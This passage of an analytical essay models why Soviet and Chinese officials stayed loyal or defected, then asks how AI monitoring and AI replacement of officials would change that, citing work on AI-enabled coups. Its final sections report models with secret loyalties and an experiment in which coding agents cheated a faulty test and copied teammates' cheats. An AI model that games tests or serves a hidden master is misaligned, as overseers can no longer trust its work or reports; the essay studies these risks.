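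Soviet factories were also too specialised for regional officials to build a business on them. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev abolished most central economic ministries and gave their work to regional councils under the provincial party secretaries. The secretaries welcomed the change, but factories could not find the parts they needed within their own regions and were reluctant to send scarce goods elsewhere. Supply problems grew worse, and Khrushchev's successors brought the ministries back. A Soviet province with a Chinese fiscal contract might have had the same supply problems.

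The economist Peter Nolan, whose work Tooze discusses, denies that China had a structural advantage over the Soviet Union. He argues that both economies were so wasteful that either could have grown quickly with the right policies. Tooze doubts some of the details but agrees that the Soviet Union had plenty of room to grow. This does not show that Soviet officials would have shared in the growth. Chris Miller's work on the Soviet lobbies suggests that many of them stood to lose from reform before they could gain from it.

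The size of Soviet heavy industry helps explain why Gorbachev could not offer most officials a bargain like Deng's. But it doesn't explain why Soviet discipline was weak, or why the trouble began in the Komsomol, which owned no heavy industry.

### Which officials each leader could win over

Padgett starts from the structure that China and the Soviet Union shared, in which ministries and state enterprises ran the economy and a parallel hierarchy of party committees oversaw them. A leader who wanted reform had to win support from at least one of four groups: provincial party secretaries, local party officials, central ministries or enterprise managers. Without that support, officials would politely agree to his orders but not carry them out.

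Deng relied on provincial and local party officials, whom Mao had unintentionally prepared for this role. In the late 1950s Mao moved 80 per cent of the central government's enterprises to lower levels of government, and central planning collapsed during the Cultural Revolution of the late 1960s. The state still owned the firms, but provinces and localities ran most of them, so when Deng let local governments keep more revenue, they already had firms that could earn it. The terms were generous for coastal Guangdong and Fujian but strict for Shanghai, which supplied a large part of Beijing's revenue. Resentment eased as the government extended the better terms to others.

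Gorbachev's main supporters were the provincial secretaries he had appointed, and their local power depended on controlling the collective farms. Chinese-style household farming would have weakened that control. Deng could offer his officials control of light industry in return, but in the Soviet Union the ministries controlled it. Gorbachev therefore tried to win over enterprise managers in 1987, and then appealed to voters. In Padgett's account, each economic failure led him to more political reform, which turned more of his own officials against him. His reforms made party posts less valuable and gave most of the officials who held them little in exchange.

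Padgett admits that he lacks the data on personal networks to test this, and he describes the chapter as interpretation, "not proof". The chapter is still a useful correction to Solnick, because if officials gained as much from Deng's reforms as Padgett thinks, Beijing did not need to threaten them often. But Padgett mainly explains why officials supported the reforms. Solnick's point about hybrid firms better explains why they did not leave with the proceeds once they were rich.

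### No elections and no right to leave

Zuenko and Savchenko put more weight on the order in which the two governments gave up power. They draw on the political scientist Tulia Falletti's study of Brazil, Argentina, Mexico and Colombia. She found that regions gained the most from decentralisation where the central government gave up political power first, because regional leaders with their own political base could then fight for money and administrative powers. The Soviet Union began with political power, while China began with administration and revenue.

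In the inequality, competitive elections lowered V for a Soviet official, because he could now lose his post even if he obeyed Moscow. They also lowered P for the winners, because Moscow could no longer easily dismiss them. Soviet republics also had a formal right to leave the union, a right that China's autonomous regions have never had. A Chinese provincial secretary could take bribes or protect local firms, but he had no legal way to become the president of a new country.

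This explains the break-up of the union in 1991 better than any difference between township firms and cooperatives. It doesn't explain why Soviet officials began to take assets, because they started about three years before the republics held competitive elections. Those elections could only have made the seizures harder to stop, although the election of factory directors had already weakened the ministries.

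### The political ties of the rich

If officials in China mostly profited from their posts, the country's richest people should include many with party ties and fewer who gave up high office to become owners. The evidence broadly fits this prediction, although it measures ties much better than motives.

Marandici reports that roughly half of the richest Chinese have links to the party-state. This is not comparable with his finding that 19 per cent of the post-Soviet rich were former high officials, because a link can be much weaker than a high post and people can form one after they become rich. He attributes many of the Chinese links to the party's efforts to recruit rich people in the mid-2000s.

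One form of this recruitment is a seat in the national legislature or its advisory body. In 2015, 203 of the 1,271 richest people in China, or 16 per cent, held one, according to China Economic Review's *China's wealthy well-represented among legislative delegates*. The share may be higher among the very richest, since Free Malaysia Today's *China's 'super rich' legislators get richer* (2018) counted 28 delegates among the top hundred. One was Pony Ma, the head of the internet company Tencent, who was worth 47 billion dollars. DW's *Rich Chinese lawmakers getting richer* (2018) reported 153 super-rich delegates in 2018, down from 209 in 2017. A seat gives business people access to officials, but holding one does not mean they used to be officials themselves.

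*The Rise of State-Connected Private Owners in China* (Bai, Hsieh and colleagues, 2020) traced who held shares alongside whom and found that the largest private owners invested jointly with state bodies. The next largest invested jointly with those private owners, and the smallest had no such ties. Between 2000 and 2019, the connected owners' share of all registered capital rose by almost 20 percentage points. Stanford SCCEI's summary of the research, *The Rise of the State-Connected Private Sector in China*, adds that the number of owners with direct ties almost tripled, and suggests that these ties may have helped private business to grow. Shareholdings do not show what any official received personally, but they show that private wealth could grow without separating from the state.

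Xiao (2021), in *Essays on Political Economy and Development*, looked at the careers of super-rich entrepreneurs before and after 1992, when Deng toured southern China to revive market reform. After the tour, smaller shares of them had worked in the state sector or belonged to the party. This counts against the idea that officials simply became China's new rich. But in a separate study of dollar billionaires, Xiao found that those with political connections were much more likely to have restructured state enterprises. Some insiders probably did turn control into ownership, as Soviet managers had, but the party stayed in power.

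### Corruption as the price of loyalty

None of these lists would reveal an official who hid his bribes or put a business in a relative's name. Critics blamed China's reforms for massive corruption, but Solnick replies that the Soviet reforms produced it too, so corruption doesn't distinguish the two cases. A Chinese official who sold permits or took a share of a local firm's profits was cheating the government, but he still needed the party to stay in power because his income came from the authority it gave him.

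The arrangement makes a serious anti-corruption campaign risky. Solnick warned in 1996 that China's recent anti-corruption drives might persuade local officials that their property would be safer if they left their posts, even though they would give up later chances to profit. In the table's terms, a campaign that stops an official from earning on the side might cut the value of his post from 16 to 10. With an asset worth 7 and an expected penalty of 1, he would stay loyal only while q exceeded 0.60, up from 0.38. The campaign would make him more loyal only if he also expected investigators to pursue him after he left.

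## Officials watched by AI: could they still enrich themselves and leave?

A Soviet director could sell steel through his deputy's cooperative because the ministry checked only the plant's revenue. A government with AI could compare the plant's deliveries with the cooperative's bank account and the deputy's new car, and might spot the scheme within days. Such monitoring matters most for an *AI-entrenched regime*, which stays in power partly by using AI to watch, advise or replace the people it once depended on. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes how soldiers and police can check a government by refusing orders or letting it fall. A regime that replaced them with AI would no longer face those checks. A regime that only used AI to watch its officials would still need them, and would have to stop them from taking its assets and leaving.

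### How monitoring changes an official's choice

In the inequality used for the Komsomol, an official stays loyal if qV > A − P, where q is the chance that the regime survives, V is the value of his post, A is the value of the asset he could take, and P is the expected penalty.

Better detection raises P. In the earlier example, with A at 10, V at 12 and P at 6, the official stayed loyal while q, the chance he gave the regime of surviving, exceeded 0.33. If AI raises the chance of punishment from one in two to three in four, P rises to 9 and he stays loyal while q exceeds 0.08, so he would stay even if he gave the regime only a one-in-ten chance.

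A falls when payments are traceable and the regime can freeze accounts, because money an official cannot move or spend is worth little to him. Lowering A by 3 has the same effect in the inequality as raising P by 3. But monitoring can also lower V if it ends the bribes and favours that came with the post.

| Situation | V | A | P | Loyal while q exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI monitoring | 12 | 10 | 6 | 0.33 |
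| Punishment more likely | 12 | 10 | 9 | 0.08 |
| Part of the asset frozen or traceable | 12 | 7 | 6 | 0.08 |
| Punishment more likely, but no more side income | 8 | 10 | 9 | 0.13 |

These figures assume that a thief pays the penalty whether or not the regime survives. Often he would not, because a regime that has fallen cannot punish anyone. If F is the penalty he expects should the regime survive, taking the asset is worth A − qF, and loyalty pays if

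q > A / (V + F).

With the same numbers, raising F from 6 to 9 lowers the required q only from 0.56 to 0.48. Monitoring is much more effective if punishment comes quickly, so that the official can't hope to escape it because the regime falls first.

### Zero Trust

China began testing AI to detect corruption among its officials more than a decade ago. Stephen Chen described one such system, Zero Trust, in the South China Morning Post in February 2019 (*Is China's corruption-busting AI system 'Zero Trust' being turned off*). The Chinese Academy of Sciences built it with the Communist Party's discipline bodies. The system could search more than 150 protected government databases. It mapped each official's family and friends and looked for a jump in savings, a new car or a bid for a government contract in any of their names. If it calculated a high enough chance of corruption, it alerted the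 authorities. It could also use satellite images to check whether a road the government had paid for in a village had been built.

Between 2012 and early 2019, China's Zero Trust system helped catch 8,721 government employees in offences such as embezzlement and nepotism. The places that used it covered about 1 per cent of the country's territory. If they also employed 1 per cent of its 50 million or more state workers, the system helped catch fewer than 2 per cent of those workers in six or seven years. Nobody knows how many others were stealing, so we can't calculate a thief's chance of being caught.

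Most of those caught kept their jobs after a warning or minor punishment. A discipline official in Ningxiang, Hunan, told Chen that the purpose was to save people at an early stage of corruption. This may be sensible, since an official who has been warned knows that investigators can see his accounts. But warnings alone do little to raise P. If a warning counts as a penalty of 1 and an official has a nine-in-ten chance of receiving one, P is only 0.9. With A at 10 and V at 12, he then stays loyal only while q exceeds 0.76.

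The researchers ran the system in just 30 counties and cities, mostly poor and far from the centres of power, to avoid a fight with powerful officials. Even so, the governments of Mayang county, Li county and Huaihua city, all in Hunan, switched it off. In Xiushui county, Jiangxi, a discipline official said nobody handed over data willingly, although "they usually comply with a bit of pressure". Others there asked what law allowed a computer to search sensitive databases. The researchers saw little or no hope of extending the system nationwide.

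It is less certain that local leaders switched Zero Trust off because it was catching them. The only explanation Chen obtained came from a researcher, who said the leaders might not feel comfortable with the new technology. The local governments did not comment. Zero Trust also had a real fault, because it could not explain its conclusions well. Whatever their motives, the officials under surveillance could turn the system off, and nobody in Beijing seems to have stopped them.

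### AI in party discipline work since 2025

Other systems have since spread much further. Zhejiang, a rich coastal province, started a platform in 2021 that now connects 153 government systems and runs more than 2,900 detection models on 6.4 billion records of official decisions. Ma Jiangbo's *用AI查贪官* ("Using AI to Catch Corrupt Officials", 2026) quotes results from the party's discipline newspaper. By August 2025 the platform had issued 198,000 red warnings, and inspectors had confirmed 73 per cent of them. The warnings produced 59,000 leads, and the province recovered 1.4 billion yuan. That is about 24,000 yuan (3,400 dollars) per lead, which suggests that most cases were small.

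Some cases were closer to the Soviet buyouts, in which the paperwork was in order but the price was unfair. Feng Jiang worked for a state asset office in the Zhejiang city of Jiangshan. When inspectors ran old records of a lighting project through the system, it flagged the winning bidder's unusually high scores, although there had been 26 bidders and no document was missing. According to Reuters' *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding*, Feng had taken hundreds of thousands of yuan from bidders to bribe members of the committees that judged the bids. A court sentenced him to two and a half years in prison. In February 2026, eight government agencies issued guidelines for using AI to check bids and supervise these committees nationwide.

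Inspectors in Wuhan combined repair accounts, staff lists and computer logs, each of which had looked normal on its own. They found that a building firm with only a handful of employees had won 66 million yuan of work on 116 housing estates. Within a month they had opened cases against nine officials.

AI may also speed up investigations. RSIS's *AI-Powered Anti-Corruption Drive* (2025), a commentary from a graduate school in Singapore, cites a case in which the language model DeepSeek traced bribes through 20 shell companies in 72 hours, which would have taken three months by hand.

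Not every system is as accurate as Zhejiang's figures imply. In an essay that Cowhig (2026) translated in *2026: AI Enlisted in PRC Efforts at Anti-Corruption*, Lü Jingsheng reports that 43 models in the city of Jingmen flagged more than 3,900 suspicious records, which yielded 85 leads, or about 2 per cent of the records flagged. False alarms weaken deterrence if honest officials suffer for them. Suppose an honest official expects to lose 2 through mistaken investigations. Even with P at 9, he stays loyal only while 12q − 2 exceeds 10 − 9, so q must be above 0.25 instead of 0.08.

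Chongqing, a municipality of provincial rank, also monitors what it calls the "political ecology" of 255 party committees. Xue (2026), in *科技赋能政治监督* ("Technology Empowers Political Supervision"), describes how 27 agencies supply data on matters such as appointments, audits and discipline. The software turns the data into an index for each committee and warns of risks. In one state-owned company it detected weak party organisation and a risk of losing state assets, the combination that preceded spontaneous privatization in the Soviet Union. By August 2026 Chongqing had issued 323 warning notices.

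Ma points out that China has no single national system. Provinces and cities build their own. Language models mostly help with guidance and paperwork, and people decide whom to investigate. The published results come largely from the agencies that run the systems, which have an incentive to report successes. These results show that AI can find some kinds of theft, but not how much it misses or whether officials now steal less.

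### Can officials still hide what they take?

Yao Qian ran the digital currency institute of China's central bank before moving to the securities regulator. In 2018 a businessman gave him 2,000 units of the cryptocurrency ether, worth 68 million yuan at its later peak, for help with raising funds. According to Caixin's *Ex-Finance Regulator Hid Millions in Crypto in Office Drawer* (2026), he kept his cryptocurrency in offline wallets in his office and believed the technology was complicated enough to hide the bribes.

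Investigators used the blockchain, a public record of every transfer, to trace the coins from the businessman's wallet to Yao's. Liao (2026) adds in *Former China Securities Regulator Took Ethereum Bribes Worth USD9.8 Million, CCTV Reports* that Yao converted 370 of the coins into 10 million yuan in 2021. The money passed through bank accounts in other people's names, which investigators linked to him by comparing data.

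The fortune was therefore worth less to Yao than its market price, because he risked exposure whenever he converted coins into something he could use. Even so, he spent some of the money, and the authorities did not open an investigation until April 2024, six years after the bribe. An official who expected the regime to fall within six years might have taken the same risk. State television covered Yao's case because investigators had solved it, so we can't tell from it how many other officials still have undetected wallets.

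### Does AI make the regime look permanent?

Research on AI and the stability of the Chinese regime mostly concerns ordinary citizens. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combines records of local unrest with records of police purchases of facial-recognition systems. Police bought more of these systems after unrest. Where they already had more, weather that usually encourages protest led to less protest. The paper concludes that AI strengthens political control, but does not claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI.

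These findings don't measure whether officials steal, but they may be relevant to q, an official's estimate of the chance that the regime will last. An official who sees protests fail has more reason to expect it to last. With A at 10, V at 12 and weak punishment (P at 1), he stays loyal only if q exceeds 0.75. If the success of AI policing raises his estimate from 0.6 to 0.9, he stays loyal even though nobody is watching him more closely.

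The sociologist Han Zhang's team analysed 51,611 Chinese government contracts for surveillance of citizens and of the state's own frontline staff, according to the Population Studies and Training Center's *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026). Many of these staff are grid workers, who watch households and settle disputes. They now carry phones that track their location, and must upload live photographs to prove they are on patrol. Cities that monitored grid workers digitally had fewer protests. This is evidence that monitoring can reduce shirking, which Harrison thought was the more common failing in the Soviet state. It is a poor guide to how monitoring would affect ministers or factory directors, because grid workers have hardly anything to take.

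*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) predicts that AI will eventually make authoritarian states less secure. AI agents might break the law or work against the regime, which cannot count on them to feel loyalty or a sense of sacrifice. AI would also put people out of work, leaving more citizens discontented. The paper has no data to support this forecast, but q would fall if officials merely found it plausible. A visible failure of the monitoring system could do more damage than slow decline, because every official would see it at the same time and know that the others had seen it.

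### Why rulers might allow some corruption

A ruler who could detect every bribe might not want to punish them all. In *Purifying the Leviathan*, Xi, Yao and Zhang (2025) argue that corruption provides income that holds a ruling coalition together, but also erodes public support and officials' loyalty. In their account, leaders tolerate corruption until the threat to the regime becomes serious enough, then turn to punishment. Qian and Tang write that China's leaders long hesitated to enforce the rules strictly because doing so might weaken local officials' incentive to promote growth. *Frightened Mandarins* finds that local officials get less done after intensive anti-corruption efforts.

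AI would let a ruler tolerate corruption more selectively. He could let an official take bribes, keep the evidence, and use it only if the official became disloyal. If the bribes raised the value of the post, V, to 16 while the evidence kept P at 9, then with A at 10 the official would stay loyal as long as q exceeded 0.06. A strict clean-up that reduced V to 8 would raise that threshold to 0.13. A corrupt official he can expose would therefore be easier to keep loyal than an honest one he pays badly.

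The bargain has two weaknesses. First, the official's savings grow over the years, and so does what he could take if he left. If A reached 14, q would have to exceed 0.31. Second, he must believe that loyalty will protect him. Kalyanpur, reviewing work by Lorentzen and Lu on China's anti-corruption campaign, reports that personal ties to Xi Jinping or his first premier, Li Keqiang, predicted protection from arrest, but ties to the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's top body, did not. An official without the right patron could be loyal and still have his file opened, and that risk lowers V for all such officials.

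A ruler might instead rely on surveillance and stop paying for loyalty. Governments' treatment of citizens offers a parallel. Xu (2020) argues that digital surveillance helps a dictator identify his real opponents, which changes his choice between repressing people and buying them off. *Digital Surveillance Shifts Authoritarian Tactics*, a summary of that research, reports that Chinese counties with digital surveillance moved towards more repression and less redistribution.

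If rulers treated officials the same way, they would save money but depend more on the monitoring. The official whose post has fallen in value to 8 stays loyal at almost any q while P is 9. If the monitoring fails and P drops to 1, he gets 9 by taking the asset and at most 8 by staying loyal, even if he is certain that the regime will survive. An official whose post was still worth 12 would stay loyal as long as q exceeded 0.75.

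### The people who run the monitoring

Soviet managers often colluded with the superiors who were supposed to be watching them. AI that compares records from separate departments makes such collusion harder, but someone still has to choose the data, set the threshold for an alarm and decide what to do about each warning. As Cowhig notes in introducing Lü's essay, how such systems work in practice depends on who controls the data and the criteria.

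Better detection also makes a dishonest inspector more valuable. When P is 9, an official who takes an asset worth 10 expects to keep only 1, so he would pay up to 9 to anyone who could delete the warning. When P was 6, he would have paid up to 6. The inspector can charge many officials and is best placed to hide his own income. He also knows everyone's secrets, which may be worth more than a factory to a rival of the ruler.

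A ruler can set a second team to watch the first, or give nobody access to the whole system. Either would reduce the danger, though the two teams might collude, as managers and their ministries did. Removing human judgement from the process would end the inspector's power to sell favours, but China's authorities have so far insisted on keeping human judgement. According to Ma, every step from opening a case to punishment needs a person with legal authority who can be held responsible.

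Lower-level officials can resist more quietly than by turning the system off, by withholding data or supplying it late. Fengjie county, in Chongqing, set up a platform in 2021 to check spending in 392 villages and neighbourhoods. The county's discipline chief told Chongqing Daily (2024) that the greatest difficulty was getting departments to share their data on time, or at all. In 2023 the county began a new system and told departments to stop treating data as their own property. A data-sharing network that the municipality built also helped to solve the problem. Such resistance can delay monitoring, but it may not last once higher authorities insist.

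Officials can also deceive the system. Beijing uses satellites to make local governments preserve farmland. *Digital Centralization and Autocracy* proposes that central leaders may trust such data too much and give bad orders, which local governments then soften by falsifying what the satellites appear to show. This is a hypothesis, and the deception may serve local people rather than enrich anyone, but it would still teach officials how to fool the system.

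Some Chinese officials appear to see chances for corrupt gain in automated government, according to Junkai Chen's survey of more than 2,000 civil servants in *Digital Technology, Meritocracy and Rent-seeking, Experiment in China* (2025). Part of the survey asked them only how many statements on a list they agreed with, so that nobody had to admit to a particular one. Chen registered the experiment a day before its listed end, which protects less against selective reporting than registering it in advance would have. The finding is still plausible, because people have to award the contracts for these systems.

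### Where could a defector take his wealth?

An official who gets hold of an asset can keep it more safely abroad, but he can still be prosecuted unless he also leaves in time. Li Yong, a former general manager of the state oil company CNOOC, kept more than 83 per cent of his illicit gains abroad through associates, according to *AI, big data to be deployed to fight graft* (Yang, 2026). He had stayed in China, and in August 2025 a court sentenced him to 14 years in prison.

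Leaving has become less safe too. According to RSIS, China's Fox Hunt operation has led to the arrest and extradition of thousands of fugitives, and the wider campaign has recovered billions in illicit funds. But an official may still find a country whose independent courts will not send him back.

Suppose he can move assets worth 10 out of the country. If other countries have open economies, he might have a nine-in-ten chance of keeping them, which makes A equal to 9. With V at 12 and P at 1, he stays loyal only while q exceeds 0.67. Now suppose that a few entrenched powers govern the whole world, each with AI that can identify and seize foreign money. If he has only a three-in-ten chance of keeping his assets, A falls to 3 and he stays loyal while q exceeds 0.17, even though his own government has not improved its monitoring.

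Rival powers might still welcome some defectors. An intelligence officer or a designer of the monitoring system could trade secrets for a comfortable life abroad. A manager with stolen money would have less to bargain with, since his hosts could take it. Even the officer would depend on his hosts' goodwill once he had told them what he knew, much as he had depended on his superiors at home. The powers might also agree to return each other's fugitives so that their own officials had nowhere to go, but each would be tempted to break the agreement when a useful defector arrived.

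Closing the routes abroad would not have stopped Soviet officials from enriching themselves, because Gorbachev's reforms let them keep assets at home, for example in cooperatives and private banks. An AI-entrenched regime that allowed private companies would create similar opportunities, although it could watch the companies more closely than Moscow did. The regime would be in greater danger if its leaders split and one faction offered to protect whatever officials brought with them, as Yeltsin did. The monitoring system's usefulness would then depend on which faction its operators obeyed.

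## Officials replaced by AI: who would be left to defect?

The plotters of August 1991 had tanks in central Moscow, but the officers of the KGB's Alpha unit did not storm the Russian parliament for them. A ruler with machines for soldiers might not face that problem. If AI did the work of officials, soldiers and managers instead of just watching them, far fewer people could refuse an order or take a factory for themselves.

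*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, notes that anyone seizing power has needed many others to cooperate. A leader with an AI workforce that answered only to him could do without most of them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies the same reasoning to dictators already in office, who depend on a coalition of supporters to run the state and prevent uprisings.

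*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, adds that this dependence restrains a government. As long as its soldiers can still refuse orders, the government can't do too much harm to them or to the part of the population they come from.

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) attributes the restraint to self-interest, arguing that governments and companies look after people who bring them money or could threaten their hold on power. The argument is about ordinary citizens, but it also applies to officials, whose work is useful to the regime and whose disloyalty would harm it. AI that did an official's job would weaken both reasons for the regime to look after him.

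A ruler gains a lot from AI even before it has replaced every official. Suppose a crackdown fails if any one of ten units refuses to take part, and each unit independently obeys with a probability of 0.9. The probability that all ten obey is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. If AI replaces eight of the units and always obeys, the probability rises to 0.9², or 0.81. Real officers watch one another, as they did in 1991, so their decisions would not be independent. But AI would still leave fewer people who could start a refusal that others might join.

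### Who would go first

Drago and Laine expect large office-based companies to replace people with AI from the bottom up. A firm that finds AI can do junior work usually stops recruiting first. As the systems improve, it lays off junior staff, then managers, until only the top executives remain. In the last and most speculative stage, the board replaces them too. Regulation, unions or sceptical bosses could slow this down, and senior people whose work depends on personal relationships would keep their jobs longer.

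Governments also have their own reasons to replace workers with AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* mentions rivalry with other states, lower costs and tighter control. A hiring freeze in a ministry would first hurt young people hoping for a career there, much as blocked promotion hurt the Communist Party's activists. Young people might also stop preparing for such careers before AI could do the work, which the paper calls "anticipatory disinvestment". The government would then have fewer capable people and depend more on AI.

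Drago and Laine expect capable robots to arrive later than AI that can do office work, so police and soldiers may keep their jobs longer than clerks. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI’s Last-Mile Problem*, stresses that surveillance does not enforce anything by itself. Autocrats still rely on people to carry out coercion, and those people can shirk, defect or disobey. The forum essay *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* describes a later stage, when robot soldiers might follow orders that human soldiers would balk at. Until then, a regime could have automated its ministries and still depend on police and soldiers who know that it is developing their replacements.

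### What the remaining insiders could take

The last people with real power would probably be the ruler's circle, the military commanders, and the engineers and managers who ran the AI. Some of what they controlled would be worth far more than a steelworks. Drago and Laine expect land, energy, data centres and robots to keep their value after most human work has lost it. At present, a rich person has to find talented people, judge them and persuade them to work for him. If he could buy as many copies of an AI expert as he could afford to run, he could get skilled work without doing any of that.

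People who owned capital by then would have a lasting advantage. Drago and Laine imagine families tracing their status to an uncle who once worked at OpenAI. Trotsky thought officials wanted property because they had children to provide for. Officials would want it more if their children could no longer earn a position of their own.

But much of this wealth would be difficult to move out of the regime's control. A data centre needs electricity, replacement chips and the protection of whoever governs the land under it. Its manager might turn his department into a company, as Chernomyrdin did with the gas ministry, but he couldn't take the building abroad, and he would own it only as long as the people with the weapons allowed him to.

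Access to a powerful model is even less like property. Like a nomenklatura post, it is a permission, and the operator can cancel it the day the official leaves. An official with a copy of the model would not need that permission, but would still need computers to run it, and the copy would lose value as better models appeared.

For elites in an AI-run regime, company shares would come closest to the property Soviet officials gained, but only if a court or ruler respected the owner's claim. Russian tycoons lost their businesses at a rate of about 5 per cent a year, under governments that still needed people to run companies. A regime whose companies were run by AI would have less reason to tolerate an owner it distrusted. Shares in a foreign company would be safer if the owner could find a country that would protect them.

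An insider could therefore control an enormous asset and still have a low A, the value of what he could take if he left. He might do better to fight for control of the regime than to leave it.

### Leaving before the replacement arrives

Officials who have not yet lost their posts may defect early, while they can still sign contracts, move money and command troops.

Suppose an official's post is worth 1 a year and he expects to hold it for 12 years, so its value to him, V, is 12. If defecting would gain him 10 (A) and the punishment for it would take away 6 (P), he stays loyal as long as he puts the regime's chance of surviving, q, above 0.33. If he learns that AI will take over his job in five years, V falls to 5 and he stays loyal only if q is above 0.80. If he would escape punishment should the regime fall, the threshold is higher in both cases, and the news about AI raises it from 0.56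 to 0.91.

Replacement also ends an official's access to the asset he could take. If he knew the exact date, he could draw his salary until the last day and then take the asset. A ruler who expected this would remove him earlier, which would give the official reason to take it earlier still. If he doesn't know the date, he has to weigh another year's pay against the risk of losing his chance to take it.

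Suppose, to keep things simple, that the regime is certain to survive, and that at the start of each year the official may lose his post without notice, with probability r. Taking the asset now is worth A − P. If he waits a year and keeps his post, he gets the year's pay and can still take the asset, so waiting is worth (1 − r)(1 + A − P). He does better to wait if

r < 1 / (1 + A − P).

| Expected penalty (P) | Gain from taking the asset now (A − P) | He waits if his yearly risk of replacement is below |
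|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 10% |
| 6 | 4 | 20% |
| 9 | 1 | 50% |

A ruler with good AI monitoring could thus replace his officials much faster than one without it. He would be wise to finish the monitoring system before he began replacing officials, and they might recognise the system as preparation for their replacement.

Expectations about AI could be enough to start a run of defections. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* and similar scenarios for describing a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He argues that people will react to what they think AI is about to do, and that their reaction could cause a sudden break before the technology arrives. Like Solnick, he compares this to a bank run. He writes about whole societies and offers historical analogies, not evidence about officials. Still, an official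 deciding whether to stay has only a forecast to go on, and he can see how his colleagues react to it.

Officials who expected AI to replace them might try to seize the government and stop the programme instead of leaving. That would also be defection, but the asset they wanted would be their old jobs. According to an article in Fortune (2026), regime insiders may withdraw their support when a dictator opens the economy and they fear that business people or opposition leaders will force their way in. Strong insiders can threaten a coup. Some of the August plotters were in a similar position, since they stood to lose their posts under the new union treaty.

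### Secrecy, payoffs and slow replacement

A ruler could try to keep his plans to replace officials secret, but he would struggle to hide the whole programme. Somebody has to test the AI systems on real work, and officials would notice that their departments had stopped hiring. He could more easily hide which officials he would replace next.

Suppose the ruler plans to replace one official in five. If he names the man, that official's V falls to 5 and he stays only while q exceeds 0.80. If he names nobody, each of the five expects 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 5, or 10.6, and stays while q exceeds 0.38, so secrecy helps the ruler. But if he plans to replace four in five without naming them, each expects only 6.4 and stays while q exceeds 0.63. If q is 0.6, all five have reason to leave, including the one he wanted to keep.

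He could also pay officials to accept replacement. According to *Gradual Disempowerment*, governments funded by oil revenue can use it to keep the loyalty of social elites and the military. A government funded by AI revenue might do the same, with fewer people to pay. In the example, a pension worth 7 would restore V to 12.

But the official has to believe that the pension will be paid. Once a machine does his job, he can no longer threaten to withhold his work, and the ruler saves money by not paying him. If he thinks the promise has an even chance of being kept, V is only 8.5 and he stays as long as q exceeds 0.47. Paying him in advance would solve this but give him less reason to stay loyal. A better compromise for the ruler would be to give him shares that would lose their value if the regime fell.

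Drago and Laine compare how the rulers of two oil states, Oman and Equatorial Guinea, treated their citizens. Both states earned slightly more than $8,000 a head from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's small entourage kept the wealth, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Drago and Laine cite research that attributes generosity like Oman's to credible threats of revolt. They doubt such generosity would last under advanced AI, since a regime that no longer feared revolt could go back to repression. Retired officials would also have reason to worry that the regime's generosity toward them wouldn't last.

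Slow replacement is a better answer to the early-defection argument than either of these. If 100 officials each serve for 20 years, about five retire every year. A ruler who fills none of the vacancies halves the staff in ten years without dismissing anybody, and those who remain can still expect full careers. V stays at 12 throughout. Senior officials may even welcome the change, because AI assistants do not compete for their posts. By the time AI can do a minister's job, the minister has few human subordinates left to help him resist.

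A ruler can replace officials this slowly only if he is secure. If he saw a rival state automating its army, he might not wait for his generals to retire. Officials also have no guarantee that the next ruler will keep to the timetable, and gradual replacement protects the regime only while they believe the pace will hold.

### Would AI subordinates be loyal?

Rulers would gain less from replacing officials with AI if the AI systems were disloyal too. *Gradual Disempowerment* says that AI systems, "if successfully controlled", do not build their own power bases, take bribes or defy authority out of conviction. A discussion published by the political scientist Rory Truex also raises the possibility that automated surveillance could free governments from relying on people with different incentives.

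The inequality for officials does not apply to a machine, which has no career to lose. *Algorithmic A-Legality* points out that nobody can put an AI agent on trial or in jail. The ruler therefore can't rely on fear of punishment and has to depend on how the developers built and trained the system.

Some developers intend their AI systems to refuse to help with attempts to take power illegitimately, as human officials might. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values that the AI company Anthropic wants its model Claude to have. In a passage quoted in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, it compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. It says that Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. The document states an intention and does not prove how Claude would behave in a coup.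 A government that trained its own models could also give them other values.

A model might instead serve someone other than the ruler. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn of secret loyalties, in which a system appears to work for its institution but advances the interests of whoever shaped it. The disloyal subordinate would then be a person again, perhaps a single engineer with more power than a Soviet minister had.

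Copies of one model are also likely to fail together. In the earlier example, two human units and eight AI units carried out a crackdown. Suppose all eight AI units run the same model, which has a 1 in 20 chance of refusing or breaking down. The order then succeeds with probability 0.81 × 0.95, or 0.77. With eight unrelated models, each with that risk, the probability would be 0.54. A ruler who wants the order carried out would prefer the single model, but if it failed, he would lose all eight units at once.

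### Cheating among AI agents

In experiments, misconduct has spread from one AI agent to another without anyone setting out to make the agents disloyal. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six commercial models. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that any correct program would fail. The instructions forbade special tricks to pass. An agent could act honestly, by submitting correct code that failed or by stopping to report the fault, or it could cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test expected.

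Only 7 per cent of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams that shared a record of their work, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced most of the difference to a sentence that told the teams their code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When agents working alone saw that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated.

In later rounds, the agents often copied one another. Among those who saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw one in the record cheated too. In another experiment, agents read in the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance of a cheat and penalised it, and 68 per cent still copied it.

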